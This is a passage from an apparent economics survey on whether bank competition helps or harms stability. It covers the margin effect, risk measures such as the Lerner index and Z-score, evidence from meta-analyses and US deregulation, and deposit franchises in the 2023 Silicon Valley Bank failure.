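With capital of 2% the U-shape is much flatter, and with 8% it disappears. A bank with capital of 8% gets safer all the way down the table, because it no longer depends on this year's interest to cover its losses. That makes the margin effect look like a weaker objection to the competition-stability view than Martinez-Miera and Repullo's main result suggests, at least if banks keep their capital when competition increases. They may not, since thinner margins also leave less profit to rebuild capital after a bad year.

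Martinez-Miera and Repullo also consider a version of their model with franchise value, in which a bank that survives can earn profits in later periods. This gives the bank a reason to choose a loan rate at which it is less likely to fail. If it charges more than 22%, that means lowering the rate. If competition has forced the rate below 22%, the bank would be safer charging more, but its rivals may not let it. Franchise value therefore affects the rate banks charge, but not how safe a bank is at a given rate.

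In the example without capital, this influence is weak at high rates. Cutting the loan rate from 40% to 20% reduces the chance of failure by 0.8 percentage points, which is worth about 0.5 to a bank with 100 in loans and a franchise worth 60. The cut also reduces expected profit on the same loans by about 9, so the bank would need a much larger franchise, or a lot of new lending, to gain from it. Franchise value also has little influence at very low rates, because there is hardly any future profit to protect.

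### Careful banks that fail more often

The margin effect also occurs when banks compete for deposits. In *Competition and risk taking in banking*, Arping (2019) keeps the 2014 draft's finding that this competition can make banks more careful but also more likely to fail.

A simplified example shows the reason for the extra care. Suppose a bank's loans will be worth anything from 0 to 400, with every value equally likely. If the bank owes depositors 60, it fails 15% of the time. If it owes 100, it fails 25% of the time. Suppose also that better monitoring raises every possible value of the loans by 10%. The first bank's chance of failure falls from 15% to 13.6%, and the second's from 25% to 22.7%. Monitoring lowers the chance of failure more for the bank that owes more, so if the two banks have the same franchise value, the second has a stronger reason to be careful.

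Competition also reduces the owners' franchise value and their gains from monitoring, which makes them less careful. The bank's debts determine which effect is stronger. Arping's 2014 draft shows that more competition makes a bank more careful if it owes little enough relative to its capital and pricing power, but a weaker bank may become more reckless. This could produce another U-shape, in which moderate competition leads to the safest loans while the bank's own risk of failure keeps rising as competition increases.

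To get back to a 15% chance of failure through extra care alone, the bank that owes 100 would have to raise the value of its loans by two-thirds. It would also have no reason to be that careful once it was as safe as before, because it is more careful only when it is more likely to fail.

The same draft suggests that competition also affects how much capital a bank wants to hold. More capital makes the bank more likely to survive and keep its franchise, but its owners then bear more of the loss if it fails. In the model, the benefit of a little more capital exceeds its cost only if the bank's franchise and capital together are worth more than what it owes depositors. Because each addition to capital makes the next one more attractive, the bank holds either as little capital as the regulator allows or as much as it can raise.

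A large enough increase in the minimum can therefore lead a bank to hold more than the minimum. But real banks are far from meeting the condition for this. A bank with deposits of 92 and capital of 8 would need a franchise worth more than 84% of its assets, whereas Demsetz and colleagues found an average of about 2%. The required value is so high partly because the model makes a total loss on the loans as likely as any other outcome. The general idea that a profitable bank has more reason to protect itself with capital is more plausible than the model's all-or-nothing choice.

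This idea offers one way to reconcile the two views. Market power could make loans riskier, as Boyd and De Nicolò argue, and still make banks less likely to fail, as the competition-fragility view holds. *Bank Competition and Financial Stability* (Berger, Klapper and Turk-Ariss, 2012) considers the possibility that market power in lending makes loans riskier. Arping summarises its evidence as showing that banks with more market power can have riskier assets but tend to be less fragile overall, partly because they hold more capital. In the example above, a bank that charges 40% and holds capital of 8% has a 1.7% chance of failure, even though 21% of its borrowers default on average. A bank that charges 10% and has no capital has a 4.8% chance of failure, although only 6% of its borrowers default on average.

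### Margin as incentive and margin as buffer

A bank's margin can protect it in two ways. It gives the owners a reason to avoid failure, because they would lose the profits they expect in later years, and it gives the bank income to cover this year's losses. The incentive depends on what the owners choose to do, but the income protects the bank even if they have been careless, provided that the losses are small enough.

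The no-gambling condition covers only the incentive, because a prudent bank in that model never loses money and therefore needs no buffer. The margin effect works only through the buffer, so Martinez-Miera and Repullo's bank could fail more often at a lower margin even if its owners had no future profits to lose and took no avoidable risks.

The two protections can change at different times. The bank in the first section has a margin of 3 points, capital of 8 and a franchise worth 60. If its owners learn that the margin will fall to 1 point from next year, the bank can still absorb a loss of 11.4 this year, but its franchise value drops to about 22, so the owners have less reason to be careful. If instead an accident wipes out this year's profit and leaves later years unaffected, the bank can absorb a loss of only 8, but its franchise is still worth about 57, so the owners have almost as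 much reason to be careful as before.

A regulator can partly replace both functions of the margin by requiring more capital. Raising future profits, for example by restricting entry, strengthens the incentive immediately, but it adds to the buffer only as the profits arrive, and only if the bank keeps them instead of paying dividends.

The distinction also affects what researchers can learn from data on banks. If banks with thin margins make riskier loans, that is evidence about the incentives of the banks or their borrowers. But if these banks fail more often, the cause might be incentives, or they might have made the same loans as other banks and had less income to cover the losses.

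## What happens to bank risk when competition changes

To find out whether competition makes banks fail, a researcher has to measure both competition and the risk of failure. Each has several measures, and these can give conflicting results for the same event.

### Concentration, market power and entry

The simplest measure of competition is concentration, such as the share of a country's banking assets that its three largest banks hold. Market power, a bank's ability to charge more than its costs, is harder to observe. Many researchers measure it with the Lerner index, which is price minus marginal cost, divided by price. If we ignore fees and running costs, the bank in the first section that lends at 8% and pays 5% for its funds has a Lerner index of 3/8, or 37.5%. If rivals force it to lend at 6%, the index falls to 1/6, or 16.7%. Researchers can also measure competition by whether the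 law lets new banks enter.

Suppose ten banks of equal size each have one region of a country to themselves. The government then lets every bank open branches anywhere. Four of the banks buy the other six and, again equal in size, compete in every region.

| | Ten regional monopolies | Four national rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the three largest banks | 30% | 75% |
| Loan rate | 8% | 6% |
| Lerner index | 37.5% | 16.7% |
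| Can a bank enter another region? | No | Yes |

Judged by concentration, competition has collapsed. But borrowers now have four banks to choose from instead of one, and they pay 2 points less.

Something similar happened in the United States, where the states and Congress removed most barriers to bank expansion between the 1970s and the 1990s. Corbae and Levine (2019) report in *Competition, Stability, and Efficiency in the Banking Industry* that the five largest banks' share of American banking assets grew by more than 60% between 2000 and 2015.

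Beck, De Jonghe and Schepens (2013) review earlier cross-country research in *Bank competition and stability* and report that more concentrated banking systems suffered fewer crises, as did more competitive ones. These findings seem contradictory if concentration is treated as the absence of competition.

In *Are competitive banking systems more stable?*, Schaeck, Cihak and Wolfe studied 45 countries and found that crises were less common in more competitive banking systems and more common in more concentrated ones. They concluded that competition and concentration are different characteristics of a banking system. They measured competition by the H-statistic, the percentage change in a bank's revenue when the prices of everything it pays for rise by 1%. Under perfect competition, revenue also rises by 1%.

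Their result for competition has not held up well. Bandaranayake, Das and Reed (2020), in *Are Competitive Banking Systems Really More Stable?*, reproduced it exactly with the original data, but it lost its statistical significance with up-to-date versions of the same variables. They also moved the end of the period from 2005 to 2011 and tried another measure of financial distress, but the estimated effects were small and still insignificant.

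The H-statistic describes a whole country, whereas the Lerner index differs from bank to bank. Beck and colleagues also argue that the Lerner index is close to the idea of franchise value, because it reflects the profits that come from pricing power. But the index also rises when a bank's costs fall. If two banks in the same town lend at 6% but have marginal costs of 5% and 4%, their Lerner indexes are 16.7% and 33.3%, although they face the same competitors.

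A bank in trouble can even have a negative index. In Beck and colleagues' data, which cover 1994 to 2009, Thailand's average is −5%. This probably reflects Thai banks' losses in the 1997 Asian financial crisis more than unusually fierce competition. In such a case, fragility causes the low index rather than the reverse.

### Risky loans and risky banks

Many studies measure a bank's risk by the share of its loans that are non-performing, meaning the borrowers have fallen behind on payments. This share reflects the borrowers' risk more than the bank's, because a bank can be safe despite having many bad loans, as the previous section showed.

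The Z-score takes capital into account:

Z = (return on assets + capital ratio) / volatility of the return on assets.

A bank's Z-score is the number of standard deviations its return would have to fall to wipe out its capital. A bank with a return of 1%, capital of 8% and volatility of 0.5 percentage points has a Z-score of 18. If its return drops to 0.5%, the score falls only to 17, but if its volatility doubles, the score falls to 9. Differences in Z-scores can therefore come mostly from volatility, which is the hardest of the three parts to estimate.

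Beck and colleagues estimate volatility over three-year windows so that the estimate can change when a bank's behavior does. Suppose a bank reports returns of 1.0%, 1.1% and 1.2% over three years. Its volatility is then 0.1 percentage points and its Z-score is 92, which would imply that failure is practically impossible. The average bank in the sample has a Z-score of about 55. Banks can also shift reported profits between good and bad years, so a high score may reflect accounting choices.

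Another difficulty is that profit enters both the Lerner index and the Z-score. If a bank with capital of 8% and volatility of 0.5 points raises its prices and its return goes from 0.5% to 1.5%, its Z-score rises from 17 to 19 even if its lending hasn't changed. Part of that increase reflects greater safety, since higher profits help a bank absorb losses, but it doesn't show whether the bank has less incentive to take risks. Beck and colleagues therefore also compared market power with volatility alone, and found that over time volatility tended to fall when market power rose.

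Researchers who study listed banks can instead use share prices to estimate the distance to default, which is the gap between the market value of a bank's assets and its debts, divided by the volatility of the assets. This measure responds to bad news faster than the accounts do, but most banks in poorer countries have no traded shares.

### Market power and safety across countries

The clearest evidence that the choice of risk measure matters comes from the study by Berger and colleagues mentioned in the previous section. Using data on 8,235 banks in 23 developed countries, they found that banks with more market power tend to have riskier loans but to be less fragile overall. A researcher who looked only at non-performing loans would have concluded that market power is dangerous, which is the opposite of what Z-scores alone would suggest.

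Beck and colleagues studied commercial, savings and co-operative banks in a wider range of countries, 79 in all. They compared each bank with others in the same country and year, so a recession or a change in the law that affected all of a country's banks equally could not produce the result.

Banks with less market power had lower Z-scores. A Lerner index one standard deviation (14.2 percentage points) lower was associated with a 28% lower Z-score. The relationship also appeared in comparisons of the same bank across years, and in data that excluded the 2007–09 financial crisis.

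This effect is smaller than it sounds. The average country has a Lerner index of 12.4%, so a fall of 14.2 points would leave a typical bank selling below cost. Banks often differ from each other by that much, but most never go through such a change themselves.

A fall in the Z-score also matters much more for a bank whose score is already low. If returns followed a normal distribution, a bank whose score fell by 28%, from 2.5 to 1.8, would see its chance of insolvency rise from 0.6% to 3.6%. A bank whose score fell from 55 to 40 would be safe either way. Real losses are more extreme than a normal distribution predicts, but the percentage change in the Z-score is still a poor guide to how many banks will fail.

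Comparing banks within countries also has a drawback. It removes differences in how open each country's banking system is, which is what governments can change. The comparison shows only that banks with better margins are safer than other banks in the same country. This could be because they face less competition, but it could also be because they are better run, since well-run banks probably have both low costs and steady profits. In their 2011 draft, Beck and colleagues say that they are careful not to infer causality.

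### Why the effect differs between countries

Beck and colleagues focused more on how the relationship between market power and bank risk varied than on its average. Losing market power was associated with a larger fall in the Z-score where deposit insurance was more generous, which fits the theory of bank risk-shifting.

The effect was also stronger where lenders shared more information about borrowers, which seems odd because such information should make lending safer. Beck and colleagues suggest that borrowers already have a good reason to choose safe projects when they know every bank will learn of a default. Lower loan rates then do less to make borrowers careful, so this benefit of competition offsets less of its harm.

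The fall in the Z-score was also larger in countries whose banks were more alike, whether because the law kept them out of businesses such as securities and insurance or because their sources of income were more similar. Banks that take the same risks tend to fail together, and a government that would close one failing bank may feel forced to rescue many that fail at once. Banks that expect a rescue have less reason to avoid the risks other banks are taking.

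The theory of the margin effect gives some reason to expect the opposite, because it implies that competition does less harm when loans tend to default together. Beck and colleagues mention this prediction, but their results suggest that the expectation of a joint rescue matters more. However, similar income is an indirect measure of how closely loan defaults are linked.

To show how much regulation could matter, they simulated a country that responds to a crisis by making deposit insurance more generous and restricting banks' activities, so that its banks become more alike. Once the model includes these characteristics, a one-standard-deviation loss of market power goes with a 17% lower Z-score in the average country and a 37% lower Z-score in the simulated one. The simulation relies on the strong assumption that differences between countries show what would happen if one country changed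 its rules. Countries with generous deposit insurance may also differ from others in ways the data do not record.

### The average of 598 estimates

Dozens of other studies have estimated the effect of competition on stability. Havránek and Žigraiová (2015), in *Bank Competition and Financial Stability: Much Ado about Nothing?*, collected 598 estimates from 31 of them. Because the studies use different units, they converted every estimate into a partial correlation, which measures how closely two variables move together when the other variables in the study stay constant. For an estimate with a t-statistic of t and df degrees of freedom (roughly, the number of observations), the partial correlation is

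t/√(t² + df).

An estimate with a t-statistic of 2 is normally considered statistically significant, but it corresponds to a partial correlation of 0.10 with 400 degrees of freedom and only 0.02 with 10,000. Under one common guideline for economics, a partial correlation of 0.07 is small and 0.33 is large. An effect can therefore be statistically significant in a study of many thousands of banks and still be too small to matter.

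The average of the 598 estimates is −0.001, where a negative number means competition reduces stability. If each study counts equally, the average is −0.012. Neither figure is significantly different from zero. The averages for developed and developing countries are also close to zero.

An average like this can be misleading if researchers do not publish results they dislike. Imprecise estimates, such as those from small samples, should fall evenly on both sides of the true effect. If researchers discard those on one side, the rest will lean towards the other. Havránek and Žigraiová found that the imprecise estimates leaned towards competition being harmful, and concluded that some researchers had dropped results that contradicted the competition-fragility view. Their corrected averages ranged from 0.005 to 0.086, depending on the method, which suggests that competition makes banks slightly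 safer, if it has any effect.

The near-zero average is better supported than the finding about missing results. Bandaranayake, Das and Reed (2019), in *Another Look at "Bank Competition and Financial Stability"*, re-entered the data from the original studies and added 762 estimates from 35 studies that the first analysis had not used. The average of all 1,360 estimates was again −0.001. But they found statistically significant evidence that researchers had suppressed results in only one of eight tests, and the sign reversed when they weighted the estimates more conventionally.

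Havránek and Žigraiová had also tried to explain why studies disagree. The replication by Bandaranayake and colleagues clearly confirmed only two of their 13 findings on this question. Studies using the H-statistic report results more favourable to competition than other studies, and it makes no difference whether a study uses data on individual banks or whole countries. The replication matched about 95% of the original data entries, so small differences in how researchers classify a study were enough to change many of the conclusions.

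Competition may affect bank risk even if the average estimate is zero. Havránek and Žigraiová acknowledge that its good and bad effects may cancel out, or that the available data may be too poor to reveal them. Their average also combines studies of loan quality, Z-scores and banking crises. If market power makes loans riskier but banks safer, as Berger and colleagues found, studies of loan quality will find that competition reduces risk, while studies of Z-scores will find that it increases risk. These results could average to zero even if both are right. Estimates could also cancel out if the relationship is U-shaped and different studies covered banks on different sides of the U.

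The average is evidence against competition having a large effect in the same direction everywhere. To learn more, researchers need cases in which competition changed for reasons unrelated to the banks' risk.

### The end of American branching limits

American states lifted their limits on in-state branching and on entry by out-of-state banks at different times. Researchers can therefore compare banks in a state that has just opened its market with banks in states that have not, which removes the effect of nationwide events.

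In *Entry Restrictions, Industry Evolution, and Dynamic Efficiency*, Jayaratne and Strahan (1998) found that banks' operating costs and loan losses fell sharply after a state allowed statewide branching, and fell less after it admitted banks from other states. Banks passed most of the savings on to borrowers through lower loan rates. The improvement seems to have come mainly from better banks growing by taking business from weaker ones.

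Suppose a state has two banks, each with half of all loans. The better bank loses 0.5% of its loans a year and the other 1.5%, so the average is 1.0%. After deregulation, the better bank expands until it has 80% of the loans. The average loss falls to 0.7%, although neither bank has become more careful. The weaker bank may be closer to failure than before, because it has lost most of its customers.

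Jiang, Levine and Lin (2023), in *Does Competition Affect Bank Risk?*, came to a different conclusion about the same wave of deregulation, finding that more competition made banks riskier and reduced their profits and franchise values. They studied the removal of barriers between states. Because banks expand more readily into places nearby, when Ohio opens its market to banks from Pennsylvania, for example, a bank in eastern Ohio should face more new competition than one in the west. This let them compare banks in the same state and year that faced different amounts of new competition.

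Corbae and Levine describe much the same mechanism. When regulators removed barriers to competition, banks' margins and franchise values fell, and banks lent more to riskier firms. Competition also led to new services and made banks more open about their finances, but these benefits did not fully offset the added fragility.

The two sets of results differ partly because they concern different reforms. Jayaratne and Strahan's strongest results are for branching within a state, where a well-run bank could quickly take customers from nearby banks. Jiang and colleagues studied competition from banks outside the state. Their evidence also comes from banks with traded shares, which are larger than most.

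A more important difference is that Jayaratne and Strahan measured risk by loan losses, while Jiang and colleagues used stock market measures, such as the volatility of a bank's shares. Competition can reduce loan losses and still worsen the stock market measures. Suppose a bank earns 3 a year before loan losses, and its losses are equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5. Competition then reduces its income before losses to 2, but its loans improve, and its losses are now equally likely to be 0.3 or 1.1.

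| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Income before loan losses | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Average loan loss | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Profit in a good year | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Profit in a bad year | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Average profit | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Swing around the average | ±25% | ±31% |

The bank's loans have become safer, because they lose less on average and the losses vary less. But average profit has fallen proportionally more than its swings have, so a good or bad year now changes profit by a larger percentage. If investors value the shares in proportion to profit, the share price becomes more volatile.

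More volatile shares do not necessarily mean a bank is likely to fail. The bank in the table still makes a profit in its bad years and has not drawn on its capital. Lower loan losses do not guarantee survival, because of the margin effect.

The findings are also about different things. Jayaratne and Strahan's result covers the average loan in a state, including the effect of better banks gaining customers, while Jiang and colleagues' result covers what happens to a bank when competitors arrive. Deregulation may well have improved lending overall while putting previously protected banks at greater risk.

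Dick and Lehnert found a similar combination in household lending, in a study that Beck and colleagues also discuss. Deregulation explained at least 10% of the rise in American bankruptcy rates, yet banks lost a smaller share of what they lent. Banks had apparently become better at judging borrowers, so they could lend more to safe customers and also accept some risky ones they would once have turned away.

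### Managers and the response to competition

In a preliminary draft, Corbae and Levine also ask what regulators could do to prevent competition from making banks fragile. In their model, a bank's manager chooses how risky its loans are. The manager and the shareholders receive fixed shares of the profits, but the manager may care less about the future.

Suppose the bank has a 98% chance of surviving each year. Shareholders value 1 received next year at 0.95 today, and the manager values it at 0.90. The manager's valuation of the bank, relative to that of the shareholders, is then

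(1 − 0.95 × 0.98)/(1 − 0.90 × 0.98) = 0.58.

This manager is less patient than the shareholders, so a franchise worth 60 to them restrains the manager's risk-taking only as much as if it were worth about 35. Two banks with the same margin can therefore respond very differently to new competitors.

Corbae and Levine conclude that regulators can let competition increase without making banks more fragile if they also require more capital and encourage managers to think further ahead, for example by letting banks reclaim bonuses after losses. The two policies reinforce each other because a higher capital requirement gives shareholders more to lose, but has little effect on a manager who ignores the shareholders' long-term interests.

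The model supports these policies only as far as its assumptions hold. It assumes that the bank picks its own level of risk, which leaves out the borrower risk-shifting that might make competition beneficial. It also assumes that all of a bank's loans succeed or fail together, which rules out the margin effect. These assumptions made the model likely to support the competition-fragility view, so the evidence from deregulation is a better reason to take that view seriously.

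### Entry rules before deposit insurance

Researchers can use nineteenth-century American banking to test how competition affects bank risk by counting actual failures. From 1863, the federal government chartered national banks and set the minimum capital that founders had to raise. The minimum was $50,000 in towns with up to 6,000 inhabitants and $100,000 in larger towns with up to 50,000.

Carlson, Correia and Luck (2022) used this rule in *The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability*. When a new census showed that a town had grown past 6,000 people, the cost of opening another bank there doubled. Banks already in the town did not have to raise more capital, but they gained some protection from new competitors. Carlson and colleagues compared these banks with banks in towns that had stayed just below the limit. A town of 5,900 people is much like one of 6,100, so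 a difference between their banks probably comes from how easily competitors could enter.

Banks in the towns with easier entry lent more, and the local economy grew faster. But these banks also took more risk and were more likely to fail.

This is probably the best evidence that competition can cause bank failures. The rule changed competition without changing the capital requirement for existing banks, and a bank's failure is a much clearer outcome than its Z-score or the volatility of its shares. The federal government did not introduce deposit insurance until the 1930s, so banks can evidently respond to competition by taking more risk even when their depositors stand to lose money, as Hellmann and colleagues claimed.

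The result is harder to apply to modern banks. National banks generally had a single office, so a bad harvest or the closure of a local employer could ruin them, and until 1914 there was no central bank to lend to them in a panic. A bank might have failed then after a loss of income that it would survive today. The evidence also does not show to what extent weaker incentives caused the failures. A bank facing new competitors might lend more because its owners have less to lose, or because it needs more loans to earn the same income.

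Towns where entry was easier had a higher rate of bank failure, but they also got more credit and more growth. Whether those gains were worth the failures depends on how much damage a failed bank did to its depositors and its town.

### What official bodies now conclude

Regulators used to see intense competition as a threat to stability, and in some countries they tolerated banking cartels for that reason. The OECD's *Balancing Prudential Regulation and Competition Considerations in Banking* (2025) concludes instead that competition can support stability, as long as regulators also supervise banks well and make them hold enough capital. The OECD's Competition Division wrote it as a background note for a Competition Committee meeting, and it does not necessarily represent the views of member governments.

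Some arguments that competition makes banking safer involve effects that studies of individual banks can miss. In a less concentrated system, the failure of one bank does less damage. A bank that is too big to fail can borrow cheaply because lenders expect the government to rescue it, and this may encourage it to take risks. Competition can also force inefficient banks out of the market before their losses grow, which thrift regulators failed to do in the 1980s.

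The OECD note also describes where the two aims conflict. If every firm that acts like a bank must first get a full licence, fewer will enter, but firms that regulators leave outside the rules may become large enough to endanger the rest of the system. Closing a weak bank makes room for better ones, but a disorderly closure can start a run on others. The note suggests matching the requirements to each bank's size and risk, and planning in advance how a failing bank can leave the market.

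The evidence for the note's more favourable view is weaker than its summary suggests. One of the main studies it cites, by Schaeck and colleagues, covers 45 countries, but its result for competition disappeared when Bandaranayake and colleagues used newer data. The note's view therefore relies heavily on the condition that supervision is good. That condition is easier to defend, since both Corbae and Levine's model and Beck and colleagues' comparison of countries suggest that the effect of competition depends on the rules around it.

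Pietro Calice, a financial-sector specialist at the World Bank, argues that stability is highest at a moderate level of competition. In the World Bank's *Finding the sweet spot between bank rivalry and safety*, he proposes that regulators work out which side of this point their country is on and choose policies accordingly. Where banks face too little competition, regulators should make entry easier and improve their plans for closing failing banks. Where competition is so intense that margins are dangerously thin, regulators should raise capital requirements during booms, limit how much banks can lend against a property, and allow some mergers.

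To follow this advice, a regulator has to know where the safest point is. In Martinez-Miera and Repullo's model, that point moves when borrowers' fortunes become more closely linked, and with enough capital, the bank in the earlier example kept getting safer as competition increased. Concentration is a poor guide to where a country stands relative to the safest point, and the Lerner index can fall because banks are in trouble. A regulator that mistakes weak banks' losses for the effects of excessive competition might approve mergers when it should be closing banks.

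Some of the World Bank's suggestions depend less on this diagnosis. In Kenya, new digital lenders could start with little capital but had to meet stricter requirements as they grew. A regulator can adopt such a rule without knowing the ideal level of competition, because a small lender does little damage if it fails and a large one must hold more capital.

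## Deposit franchises and the bank failures of 2023

The failure of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) is hard to reconcile with the view that a valuable franchise makes a bank careful. Almost all its deposits were in business accounts that paid very little interest, so it had a lot to lose by failing. It still invested heavily in long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose, and in March 2023 its depositors rushed to withdraw their money. Signature Bank and First Republic had similar deposits and failed in the same crisis.

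### How rising rates make deposits more profitable

A bank's deposit beta is the share of a rise in market interest rates that the bank passes on to its depositors. For American banks it has historically been about 0.4, according to Drechsler and colleagues. At that beta, if the market rate rises from zero to 5%, the rate a bank pays on deposits rises from zero to 2%, and its margin on deposits grows from zero to 3 percentage points.

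Higher rates also reduce the value of long-term loans and bonds, as they did with the thrifts' old mortgages. In the year before SVB failed, long-term rates rose by 2.5 percentage points. American banks held $17 trillion of long-term assets, which lost about 4% of their value for each point, or $1.7 trillion in all. The industry's capital was only $2.2 trillion. But short-term rates had risen by nearly 5 points, and banks earned an extra 3 points on $17 trillion of deposits, or $510 billion a year. At that pace, they would recover their losses in a little over three years.

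Drechsler and colleagues calculate the value of the deposit franchise as

D × [(1 − β)r − c]/(r + δ),

where D is the bank's deposits, β its deposit beta and r the interest rate. The yearly cost of serving each unit of deposits is c, and δ is the share of deposits that leaves each year in normal times. At low rates the value is negative, because the margin on deposits does not cover the cost of branches and staff.

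An example bank has assets of 100 and deposits of 92. Half its assets are short-term and keep their value. The other half are long-term, with payments that shrink by 10% a year, as its deposits do. Its deposit beta is 0.4 and its deposits cost 1.2% a year to serve, the averages Drechsler and colleagues use in their example. Interest rates then rise from 1.5% to 4%, roughly as the ten-year rate did between 2021 and the end of 2022.

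| | Rate of 1.5% | Rate of 4%, no run | Rate of 4%, 40% of deposits leave | Rate of 4%, 95% of deposits leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assets at market value, before paying out withdrawals | 100.0 | 91.1 | 91.1 | 91.1 |
| Deposits before withdrawals | 92.0 | 92.0 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| Deposit franchise | −2.4 | 7.9 | 4.7 | 0.4 |
| Value of the bank | 5.6 | 7.0 | 3.8 | −0.5 |

If the depositors stay, the bank gains slightly from higher rates, because its deposit franchise gains more value than its assets lose. If 40% of the deposits leave, the bank loses part of the franchise but remains solvent. If 95% leave, almost none of the franchise is left to offset the loss on its long-term assets, and the bank is insolvent.

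### A run on the franchise

Insured depositors have little reason to leave, so the danger comes from deposits above the insurance limit. These made up 39% of domestic deposits at the average bank in Drechsler and colleagues' sample of 714, close to the third case in the table. SVB was closer to the last case. There, an uninsured depositor does well to stay if the others stay, since the bank is then worth 7. If the others leave, the bank cannot repay everyone, so it is better to leave first. Either expectation can be self-fulfilling. Chicago Booth's *Rising Rates Are Like a Sugar High for Banks* describes how SVB's customers left quickly once they learned of its large investment in long-term bonds.

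In the standard theory of bank runs, a bank fails because it has to sell its loans cheaply to pay the depositors who leave. The bank in the table sells everything at full market value and fails anyway. Rules that make banks hold easily sold assets therefore do not prevent this kind of run. Selling the franchise would not help either, because a buyer would fear that the remaining depositors would leave before the sale closed.

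Uninsured deposits put more of a bank's franchise value at risk when they are cheap than when they are expensive. Citigroup, for example, had many uninsured deposits but paid close to the market rate on them, so it had little franchise value to lose if depositors left.

Drechsler and colleagues estimate that the average bank's deposit franchise rose from about 0% of its assets in 2021 to 11% just before SVB failed, while its assets lost about 8% of their value. Without the deposit franchise, about 26% of the banks would have been insolvent. But most had enough insured deposits to survive a run by uninsured depositors, and the researchers conclude that fewer than 1% were exposed to such a run, essentially the banks that failed. They made these estimates after the failures, so the close match is weaker evidence than an accurate forecast would have been.

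The bank in the example could have protected itself from a run by holding only short-term assets. But if rates had fallen from 1.5% to zero, its deposit franchise would have been worth minus 11 and the bank would have been insolvent. With half its assets long-term, the bank would have been worth 4.5, because long-term assets gain value when rates fall.

To be safe whether interest rates rise or fall, a bank needs more capital. If half its deposits are uninsured and their beta is 0.5, Drechsler and colleagues calculate that capital of 20% of assets would protect it at any interest rate, and 9% would be enough if rates never exceeded 10%. The required capital rises with the profitability of the uninsured deposits. In the older theory, a valuable franchise partly substitutes for capital as a restraint on risk, but here a bank needs more capital because depositors can destroy its valuable franchise.

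Competition for deposits can weaken such a bank even if no depositors leave. Suppose the market rate is 4% and rivals force the bank in the example to pay 2.8% on its deposits instead of 1.6%. Its margin then only just covers the cost of serving depositors, so the franchise is worth nothing and the bank is insolvent. A bank that had expected to pay 2.8% would presumably have bought fewer long-term assets, so the danger is competition that arrives after the bank has bought them. Banks did have to pay more over time, with the average beta on uninsured deposits rising from 0.37 in February 2023 to 0.58 a year later.

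Well before SVB failed, economists were studying how competition for deposits interacts with self-fulfilling runs. In *Deposit Competition and Financial Fragility*, Egan, Hortaçsu and Matvos (2017) used data on American banks. Drechsler and colleagues cite their work for identifying possible runs through structural estimation, which means fitting a model of people's choices to the data.

### Does the franchise gain or lose value when rates rise?

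Some central bank researchers support the view that the deposit franchise offsets losses on long-term assets. Pancaro and colleagues, writing for the European Central Bank, find that deposit franchises in the euro area had positive value when long-term rates were above 1.8%. When rates were very low, the franchise was a liability for nearly every bank they studied. They describe a profitable deposit franchise as stabilising, but warn that a loss of confidence can cause a run. The San Francisco Fed also argues that franchise value could offset some of the losses of 2023.

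DeMarzo, Krishnamurthy and Nagel reject this argument in *Interest Rate Risk in Banking* (2024). They agree that banks earn more on deposits when rates rise, but point out that investors also discount future profits more heavily. With a beta of 0.4, deposits of 100 bring in 1.2 a year at a market rate of 2%, and 2.4 at 4%. If the deposits stay forever, the two streams have the same value today, because 1.2/0.02 and 2.4/0.04 both equal 60.

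The gain in Drechsler and colleagues' calculation comes from two other sources. Running costs do not rise with interest rates, so their present value falls when rates go up. And because existing deposits are gradually withdrawn, a bank gains from earning more on them while they remain.

DeMarzo and colleagues object to both. Banks also earn a fixed premium on their loans, which exceeds running costs at the typical bank. Suppose the premium brings in 2.0 a year and costs are 1.9. The remaining 0.1 is worth 5 at a discount rate of 2% but only 2.5 at 4%, so this part of the franchise loses value when rates rise. They also note that deposits in the banking system grow with the economy instead of shrinking.

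The second objection is weaker than the first. Drechsler and colleagues leave out future customers because they assume that winning them costs as much as they are worth, and deposits can grow even if that is true. But a full account of a bank's franchise should include its lending, since one cannot tell from the deposit franchise alone whether the whole bank gained or lost.

DeMarzo and colleagues estimate that the median American bank's franchise value fell by about 2.2% of assets between mid-2021 and early 2023, on top of losses of about 3.6% on its securities. Most banks still had enough franchise value left to be solvent as long as they stayed open. The banks with the largest securities losses also had the most valuable franchises in 2021.

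These estimates assume that no run takes place, or that the government lends enough to stop one. Erica Jiang (2025), in a discussion also titled *Interest Rate Risk in Banking*, calls this the best scenario for banks. A study she wrote with Matvos, Piskorski and Seru had found that a third of American banks were at risk of a run without government help. DeMarzo and colleagues think their results can justify letting banks stay open despite large losses on their assets. In the 1980s, regulators let troubled thrifts stay open because they expected them to recover, with bad results at the thrifts that did not.

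The evidence from share prices is inconclusive. Bank shares kept pace with the rest of the stock market until SVB failed, then dropped by 20%, which Drechsler and colleagues take as evidence that the offset worked until depositors ran. DeMarzo and colleagues find that banks' market value fell between mid-2021 and the end of March 2023 by roughly the amount of their securities losses. That would mean the rest of the business roughly kept its value and so did not offset the losses. But the period ends about three weeks after SVB's failure, so the fall probably reflects fear of further runs as well as higher interest rates.

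### What banks believed about their own risk

In their 2021 annual reports, most of the 56 publicly traded bank holding companies studied by DeMarzo and colleagues predicted that a rise in interest rates would increase the market value of their equity. These included companies with large holdings of long-term bonds. DeMarzo and colleagues blame regulatory guidance, which encouraged banks to treat slow-moving deposits as if they were long-term fixed-rate debt. A bank that did this would think its long-term bonds and its deposits offset each other.

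Both sides of the dispute find that banks with lower betas tend to hold more long-term assets. Drechsler and colleagues argue that these assets protect a bank as long as its depositors stay, while DeMarzo and colleagues argue that they steady its yearly income but make its market value more sensitive to interest rates. Whichever view is right, a bank with a valuable deposit franchise may buy more long-term bonds because it believes they make it safer.

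Some banks may have behaved worse than that explanation implies. *Book Value Risk Management of Banks* (2024) reports that in 2022 banks used derivatives to protect only 6% of the industry's assets from interest-rate changes. The banks most vulnerable to losses and runs reduced their protection, which favoured short-term gains but exposed them to larger losses if rates kept rising. They may have misjudged where rates were going, or they may have been gambling on recovery, as the insolvent thrifts did.

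### A direct test of the incentive

Researchers can also use changes in interest rates to test whether franchise value restrains risk. Suppose market rates rise by 2 points. A bank with a beta of 0.2 gains 1.6 points of margin on its deposits, and a bank with a beta of 0.6 gains 0.8. The first bank has more future profit to protect, so it should become more cautious.

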